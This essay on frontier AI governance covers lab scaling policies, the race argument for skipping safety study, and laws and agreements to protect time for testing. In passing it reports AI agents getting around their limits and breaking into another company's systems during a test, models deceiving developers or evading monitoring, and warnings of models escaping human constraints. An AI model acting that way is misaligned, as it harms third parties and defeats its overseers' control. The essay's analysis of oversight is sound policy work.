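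The promise always had an exception, whose history Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

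Anthropic dropped the promise itself in version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

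The second justification Williams and Freund report is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem for contained study because a tester whose result could stop the whole company is under pressure to find it inconclusive.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. Its existing safeguards stayed in place, but some stronger ones it had promised, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, became recommendations. In return, Anthropic began to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

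An appendix on competitors connects the two lists. In it, Anthropic commits to staying in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were lax, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable.

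Suppose two companies make the new kind of promise, each agreeing to adopt a strong safeguard once the other has. If neither moves first, both keep the weaker one, even though both would have accepted the stronger one. Under the older kind of promise, both would start with the strong safeguard and keep it until one of them dropped it. The new kind also requires each company to find out what its rivals are doing, which is difficult when so much happens before release.

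Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to retain a promise nobody will honour. They see three options, which are to honour the promise and fall behind, to retain it and use the exception, or to drop it openly and offer more transparency, and they prefer the last.

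Williams and Freund are right about honesty, but a company could make a smaller promise that it can keep whatever its rivals do, such as two weeks of contained study before ordinary staff use a new frontier model. They themselves suggest unconditional promises on staffing and board approval. The collective action problem is a good reason not to promise an indefinite halt, but it is a poor reason for refusing to promise any wait.

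### The newest version, and the August decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the argument about competitors almost word for word. It also keeps the admission that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected this situation to arise.

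Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that automates research. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by being able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Now the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

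METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up used a different baseline, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic must be close to it. Anthropic recommends that any company past the threshold make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even a top-tier state could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, and that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, thorough logging and systematic alignment tests, but says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

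Anthropic concluded in its risk report of 14 August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. That condition is important because Anthropic also disclosed unmonitored agents in the same report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its halt. According to Axios, Anthropic's position was that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a halt.

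By late August, something like the situation in Anthropic's policy had arisen, but OpenAI was the leading developer that had stopped some of its training, and Anthropic was the leading developer that went on. Anthropic would reply that its safeguards were strong, so it was not the reckless competitor the policy describes. OpenAI's staff might have felt less sure. This is the weakness of a rule that depends on rivals, since every company is a rival to others and few consider themselves careless.

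Anthropic may have slowed down more than it announced. A Chinese newspaper, 北京商报, reported in late September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen the settings of some RL environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper names no source for this, so the report needs confirmation.

### What other companies may do if a rival is careless

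OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their precautions depend partly on what competitors do, OpenAI in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind in the *Frontier Safety Framework* it published in February 2025.

| Policy | What has to happen | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
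| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, if this adds little risk, OpenAI admits it publicly, and it remains more protective than the rival |
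| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Decide not to follow parts of its own framework |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals do not adopt strong safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Keep to its own plan, without the stronger safeguards it recommends to everyone |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, because it has to identify a particular rival and keep its own safeguards stronger than that rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is so general that the company could use it to justify almost anything, since some developer will always be doing less. Anthropic's current policy needs no such clause, because the company no longer promises the stronger safeguards unless its conditions hold.

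OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its own safeguards had reduced the risk enough, not by relying on its clause. It is now rewriting the framework, and the new version will show whether two halts made it more or less willing to promise another halt.

### The argument that someone worse will build it anyway

A careful developer can defend going ahead with an argument that has four premises:

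1. If it waits, it will lose the lead.
2. The rivals who would take the lead are less careful.
3. Who leads makes a large difference to how safely powerful AI arrives.
4. By staying in the race, the careful developer does not make everybody go faster.

If all four premises are true, waiting could make the world more dangerous even when the developer's own model needs more study. People often accept this conclusion because one or two of the premises seem obvious, but it depends on all four.

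OpenAI's halts suggest that a company can pause for a few weeks without losing its position. Anthropic had a similar experience in June, when a US government order took its two most advanced models off the market for almost three weeks. But several companies would probably pass a developer that paused for a year, because AI systems now improve so much in a few months.

How far a company falls behind also depends on what it delays. If it stops training, it loses all the progress it would have made. If it only keeps ordinary staff from using a finished model, they can keep working with the previous one. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In four weeks with the old model, staff would do as much as they would have done in about three weeks and two days with the new one, so the company would fall behind by less than five days. Four weeks of contained study before internal use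 would therefore delay the company much less than a four-week halt in training. The difference shrinks if each new model is much better than the last. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose two weeks.

Governments could use the same reasoning about a lead over other countries. Condon quotes President Trump, who refused in September to slow down: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". If the United States really is far ahead, its companies have less reason to worry about delay and can give up some of that lead to study their models. Politicians more often treat a large lead as something to protect whatever the consequences.

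Some developers take fewer precautions than OpenAI and Anthropic, most clearly those that publish their weights. But the case for going ahead depends on which rival would take the lead, and that is usually the company in second place. When OpenAI halted in August, the obvious beneficiary was Anthropic, which has its own system of risk reports and outside reviews. OpenAI would have had trouble explaining what danger it was preventing if it had gone ahead to stop Anthropic from leading.

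The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. American companies publish weights too. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's new model passed 65% of the tasks in the company's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores don't show how long the gap would take to close. A six-month delay might let a developer that is several months behind take the lead, but a two-week delay is unlikely to, particularly if other closed developers are still ahead of it.

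Anthropic's history is good evidence that a company at the frontier can influence others. According to Williams and Freund, eleven companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's 2023 policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks. A company that had never trained a frontier model would probably have had less influence.

But a developer can also influence others for the worse. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promises will now copy its retreat, without adding the risk reports. Influence also requires only a place near the front, so a developer that falls from first to third can still publish its safety research and set an example. Anthropic's fear of losing the ability to do such research seems exaggerated for short delays, since METR and Redwood Research have done some of the year's most useful work without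 a frontier model of their own. They did need access to other companies' models, which those companies must be willing to provide.

**Speeding up the race.** This is the hardest premise to defend. In every race model from the last section that varied the number of competitors, adding competitors made the race more dangerous. People who played the race as a game for money became more likely to take risks after their opponent did. When a careful company announces a stronger AI model, its competitors learn what is possible, and investors learn that such work is worth more funding. Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's answers.

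Defenders of going ahead can reply that the race would be nearly as fast without any one company, because its researchers would find other jobs and somebody else would buy its computer chips. That is plausible for a small developer, but much less so for Anthropic or OpenAI, because each sets the standard that the other has to beat. A company that claims its place at the front gives it great influence over safety can't easily deny that it also affects how fast the race goes.

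The four premises therefore best support going ahead when the alternative is a long halt by one company and a clearly less careful rival is close behind. They give only weak support for skipping a few weeks of study when the nearest rival is about as careful.

### Adding the lead to the calculation

The earlier formula counted study as worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H*, the expected harm it prevents, is greater than *C*, the cost of the delay. To include the danger of being overtaken, let *q* be the chance that the delay hands the lead to a worse developer, and *L* the added harm to be expected if it does. Study is then worthwhile when

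*p* × *d* × *H* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

In the earlier example, four weeks of study prevented $300 million of expected harm and cost $200 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. The study is no longer worthwhile if *q* × *L* is greater than that.

*L* comes from comparing the two developers' chances of causing the harm. In the example, the careful developer starts with a 1% chance of a dangerous fault. Study finds 30% of such faults, so the developer's chance of causing the harm falls to 0.7%. If the rival's chance is 3%, the rival's lead adds 2.3 percentage points of risk. With a harm of $100 billion, *L* is $2.3 billion, and the study is no longer worthwhile if *q* is above about 4.3%. The table repeats this for other rivals and for a much larger harm. All these numbers are invented, as are the ones they build on.

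| Rival's chance of causing the harm | Study pays if *q* is below (harm of $100 billion) | Study pays if *q* is below (harm of $10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (as careful as the developer after its study) | Any value | Any value |
| 1% (as risky as the developer without its study) | 33% | 99% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The 1% row gives the best answer to the common excuse that someone worse would otherwise take the lead. If the rival's only failing is that it doesn't study its models, a developer that skips its own study to keep the rival out of the lead ends up with the same 1% risk. Apart from the money it saves, it gains nothing by winning. The excuse holds only if the rival is worse than the developer would become by hurrying.

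The last column shows that a larger harm no longer settles the question, because it also makes losing the lead worse. When the harm is enormous, *C* hardly matters, and the developer has to compare the risk that study removes (0.3 percentage points in the example) with *q* times the rival's extra risk. Two people can agree that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about a month's delay if one thinks a dangerous rival is a week behind and the other thinks a year.

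Suppose a developer knows only that its lead over a rival with a 3% risk is equally likely to be any length up to a year. Each week of lost progress then has about a 1.9% (1 in 52) chance of handing over the lead. For a four-week halt in all development, *q* is 7.7%, which adds about $177 million to the cost. The total rises to $377 million, more than the $300 million of harm the halt prevents, so the rival's presence reverses the result.

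Some study can still be worthwhile when the developer has a rival. In the week-by-week version of the example, the first week of study was worth $150 million and the second $80 million, and each cost $50 million. The risk of losing the lead adds about $44 million to the cost of each week, bringing it to about $94 million. The first week is still worth its cost, but the second, which was worthwhile without a rival, no longer is.

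The result changes again if training continues and only internal use has to wait. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, waiting four weeks to use it sets the company back by two-thirds of a week. *q* falls to about 1.3%, and *q* × *L* to about $29 million. The whole study then costs $229 million and prevents $300 million of harm, so the full four-week study is better than none. A company that wants to study its models despite competition should therefore look first for forms of study that let other work continue.

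The formula counts only the danger from the leader, which exaggerates the importance of *L*. A reckless company in second place can also cause a disaster, even if a careful one stays ahead of it. The formula also leaves out rivals' reactions. If they slow down when the leader does, *q* becomes smaller. If they speed up whenever the leader releases something, that harm should count against going ahead.

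### Those who reject the argument

Some of the strongest criticism targets Anthropic because it says so much about the danger. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

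The charge of racing directly challenges the claim that a careful developer can keep competing without making things worse. The number of signatures is less informative, because the signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

Anthropic's defence, essentially the reasoning in its policy, is that if it stopped, others would continue and it would lose the chance to make the technology safer. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real. But they argue that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic ought to campaign for such regulation harder than it has.

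Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed the companies' employees in an October post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who stay often argue, much as the companies do, that someone less careful would take their place. Their argument depends on similar premises: the replacement would be worse, the job affects how safe the models are, and the employee's presence doesn't help the company go faster or look more responsible than it is. Someone who can stop a dangerous training run has a good case for staying, but someone whose warnings managers ignore, or whose work mainly makes the product easier to sell, has a poor one.

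The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he stayed and considered current models low-risk. They seem to disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether working at the company reduces it.

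David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Its two halts support the claim that it slows down. Days later, OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. They told the Associated Press that they dispute this account, and they fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that safety concerns were the reason.

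These disputes affect the argument for going ahead, because a company is a better leader than its rivals only while someone inside it can tell it to stop. A developer that loses its most cautious staff in trying to stay ahead becomes more like the competitor it feared. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August halt and described the aim as giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Freedman doubts that voluntary action will be enough. He thinks how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its own models' alignment.

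## How could time for study be protected?

A careful developer loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. In the earlier example, a four-week halt in all development had a net benefit of $100 million before counting the risk of losing the lead to a more dangerous rival. That risk added a cost of $177 million, which made the halt not worthwhile. A rule that stopped the rival for the same four weeks would remove the added cost. Even a rule with a 50% chance of holding the rival back would cut it to about $88 million, making the halt worthwhile again. On these invented numbers, any chance above about 44% would be enough.

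A rule with gaps can therefore still protect time for study if it covers the rival that matters at the dangerous stage. The table compares the main laws and proposals, few of which would make any developer wait.

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | Stage it covers | How anyone would check | How a rival could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework (June 2026) | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | Government testers use the model | Decline to take part |
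| California's SB 53 | Large developers above a computing threshold | Release and, through plans and summaries, internal use | Published documents, incident reports, fines | Write an undemanding plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same stages | Incident reports to a state office, fines | Write an undemanding plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Development and release of models for the EU market | Reports to the EU's AI Office | Keep the model off the EU market |
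| National law that OpenAI called for (September 2026) | The few most capable US developers | Testing, and incidents during development | Independent assessors | Develop the model abroad |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | US frontier developers | Any point at which a court finds an imminent catastrophe | Outside evaluators without a licence | Choose a lenient evaluator |
| Only released models for AI research | Companies that agree, or all if a law required it | Internal use | Records of which models staff and agents run | Release a model in name only |
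| Shared capability limits (November 2026) | Developers that agree | Training | Not settled | Improve the model in ways the measure misses |

### Thirty days for the government

The US framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Participating developers let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners first get access, which can be well before general release.

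Thirty days is longer than the couple of weeks that the Frontier Model Forum allows for close study of a model near a danger threshold. But the order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a pathogen falls outside the order unless it also has advanced cyber capabilities. The order also doesn't keep the developer's own staff from using the model during the 30 days.

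Competition shortened this period before the framework existed. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong. Just Security, a legal and policy site, reports that he withdrew it hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

The framework has since become harder to refuse. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations and waited until July for permission to launch them broadly. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a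 De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice.

If developers fear the consequences of refusing, the framework may hold back more rivals than a voluntary one normally would. But the administration finished it in early August and kept it secret, so outsiders can't tell what it requires of developers.

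This secrecy illustrates a wider objection to contained study, that the public learns less about powerful models while a few insiders learn more. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming one political party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other's. The LessWrong post includes a complaint that most staff at the companies have no security clearance, so they can't learn how the system works either.

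Some secrecy is justified, because a developer could train its model for a published benchmark and a detailed account of unfixed software flaws would help attackers. But the government could keep the test questions and the flaws secret while publishing how long each review took, which kinds of risk it covered and what the government decided. A developer can also disclose a model's existence and dangers while the model is still in containment. OpenAI warned the public about Astra's hacking skills almost four weeks before the release gave anyone outside the company access.

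### Laws that reach internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and the danger that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that danger, by default every three months.

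SB 53 is thus one of the few laws that cover a model before release. But it does not require a company to study the model for any set period before staff use it, so a company could comply with a plan that lets staff start immediately. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI may approve a model for further development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

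Quarterly summaries are also slow, so one could reach the state after a model like Anthropic's Model 2 had already helped build its successor. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of waiting, which was $50 million a week in the earlier example.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition centres on deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developer, so it might not cover a break-in at another company during a test. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's proposal to require developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation. That duty would have covered Hugging Face, which had to discover the attack itself.

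Late amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely into line with California's law, including on internal use. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, which helps the state respond but adds no time for study.

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Developers that sign the Code also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to give the EU's AI Office a report on it by the time it goes on the market. These duties start earlier than most rules do, but they depend on the developer putting the model on the European market, so a model kept for internal use, like Model 2, could fall largely outside them.

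### What a national law could add

A federal law could bind every American developer, so none could gain from a weaker state's rules. Lehane calls for mandatory national requirements that depend on what a model can do, with common tests, independent assessment and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state bills, including California's SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane names no minimum period of study, but his proposal would still help protect time for it if assessors could refuse to approve a model until they had finished their work.

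In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

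The test for blocking a model is a poor fit for contained study, because the government would need strong evidence that a model is dangerous before it could secure the time to find out whether it is. The Center for American Progress proposes a more suitable power, which would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote of Congress to overturn the decision. If reasonable suspicion were enough for a hold of a few weeks, testers could use that time to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

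Whatever the test, the government needs authority from Congress to make it binding. A second article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made its June framework mandatory without a new law or existing statutory authority, which the order did not invoke.

Critics of licensing object that it protects the companies already in front. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, warns that a licensing regime could become a "competitive moat". A large company can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand a month's delay more easily than a new one can. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and leave out startups and researchers far from the frontier. He adds that these laboratories largely write their own rules today, which does little to check their power.

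I expect a rule with Lehane's limits to help challengers more often than it hurts them, because it slows the leaders while everyone else catches up.

The objection is stronger once a challenger reaches the frontier, because it must then pay for the same assessments from a smaller income. Public funding for assessors would reduce that disadvantage.

### Allowing only released models in AI research

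Dwarkesh Patel proposes that companies build new models using only models already available to the public. Staff could test an unreleased model but could not let it write training code or generate data for its successor, which is the most dangerous kind of internal use.

If a new model takes 12 weeks to reach the public, the company loses about two weeks of progress for a model that would have made research 20% faster, and six weeks for one that would have doubled its speed. A company facing the larger loss would be tempted to cut the study short to release the model sooner, so the rule would work best alongside a minimum study period.

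Checking compliance would require access to the company's records of which models its staff and agents run. Someone would also have to decide what counts as released, since a company could offer a model to a few customers at a very high price and then use it freely itself. The rule would also need to distinguish research from testing, because one way to test whether a model can automate AI research is to have it do some.

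### An agreement to slow down together

Developers could also protect the time themselves by agreeing to limits that apply to all of them. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition by employees of frontier AI companies, argues that society may need more time as AI research becomes automated, but that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, though it does not call for a pause.

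*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first signatures on 28 July, and the number later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the idea the same day and called centralised control of AI the greater danger, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). The petition shows wide agreement among senior researchers, but it does not bind their employers.

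Four months later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more specific plan, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It would set a series of shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify a level for the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for breaking the agreement.

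### The trouble with perplexity

As a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before RL. A tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. Over *N* pieces,

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = *e*^loss,

where *n* = *N*. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely pieces. Lower numbers are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, and that models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. In perplexity, that is a fall from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

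The measure is useful because it is a single number that a developer knows before RL begins, so a limit could take effect early. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they show competitors where it stands. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when they can see each other's progress, which suggests why publishing such figures matters.

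On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and explained why they make a poor limit by themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss does not depend on RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his comparison of loss with the AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability.

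| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss had scores ranging from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by changing what they train on or how they format the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack supports this concern, because the habits behind it came from RL that had rewarded agents for getting around their limits.

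Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has grown 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34. That would add a lot of time for study, but it is close to the best case, because developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

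The same weakness affects laws that use a computing threshold, such as SB 53. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that reasoning training can yield large gains with relatively little computing power. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned early on that governments were building their rules around pretraining just as companies turned to other methods. As for tests of capability, the startup founder Siméon Campos says in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that companies could try to "game" the benchmarks to get around regulation.

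The best reply is to use several measures and have outsiders take them. A company can make one number look better fairly easily, but it would struggle to make a model look weak on every test and still sell it as strong. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also sets out a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

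Such evaluators could also make the perplexity scores comparable across companies. Each company measures its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores fall but not the scores themselves. An evaluator could test every company's model on the same secret collection of new text and measure the loss per character, since models divide text into pieces differently.

### Would an agreement be legal?

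American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies can separately decide to study their models for a month before release without making any agreement. But if they promise each other to do it, they are also agreeing to keep new products off the market for that month, as a cartel might.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and the argument for a joint halt in AI development is similar to that claim.

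On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs would normally need evidence that the companies had agreed to something, and public statements of support are weak evidence of that. But successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its researchers out of meetings with rivals.

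Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. The argument for a waiver is that, to agree on time for study, companies would have to share information that antitrust lawyers tell them to keep private, such as how capable their next models are and when they plan to release them. But companies could also use these talks to delay products for profit, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman themselves credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

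Altman thinks safety work doesn't need to wait for an antitrust waiver. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer does not prevent a private lawsuit.

Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, because sharing them leaves each company free to compete. A joint halt needs firmer protection. The cleanest solution would be a law that sets the waiting period, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

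### Penalties after the fact

A government can also act after a release or an accident, and developers who fear this may be more careful beforehand. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic removed the models for everyone, and by 1 July the government had allowed it to restore them.

The department based the order on its power over exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this power applies, because a customer sends a question and receives an answer without getting the model's weights. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the government had created an arbitrary licensing system that acts only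 after release. Developers can't prepare for a standard they have never seen, so an order like this encourages them to stay on good terms with officials more than to study their models.

California took a different approach on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case directly concerns containment because the harm happened during a test, when no customer was using the models. If California wins, developers will have to consider their liability for a containment failure before they start a test.

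Lawsuits can change a company's calculation only if it expects to pay for much of the harm. The company in the earlier example would have to bear a third of the harm before the first week of study was worth its cost, and two-thirds before all four weeks were. A large judgment might cover that much of the harm from a break-in, but no company could pay for a pandemic. To sue, victims also have to know who harmed them. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate and a clearer view of internal deployment.

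### Developers in other countries

American rules do not bind Chinese developers. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, warned in June that restricting access to American models would undermine the strategy of winning a global race. Axios reported at the time that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Those evaluations predate Astra, but they suggest that a lead in general ability may not extend to every dangerous skill.

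Chinese companies do face controls. According to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. This control comes before public release, but it mainly concerns content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they add little to the study of a model before internal use.

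China's stated position has moved closer to the American debate. The Chinese news site ifeng reported on 3 November that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Neither statement commits China to slowing down, but standards for the whole life cycle would have to cover models in training.

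Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes starting with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. These would be easier to agree on than a limit, since a country can report an accident without giving up any progress. A limit would also be much harder to check, because each government would want proof that the other had no stronger model in a closed data centre.

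The need for China's agreement depends on the length of the wait. With a lead of some months over China, the United States could require four weeks of study before internal use without waiting for it to agree. But American companies would have good reason to demand a treaty with inspections before a year-long halt.
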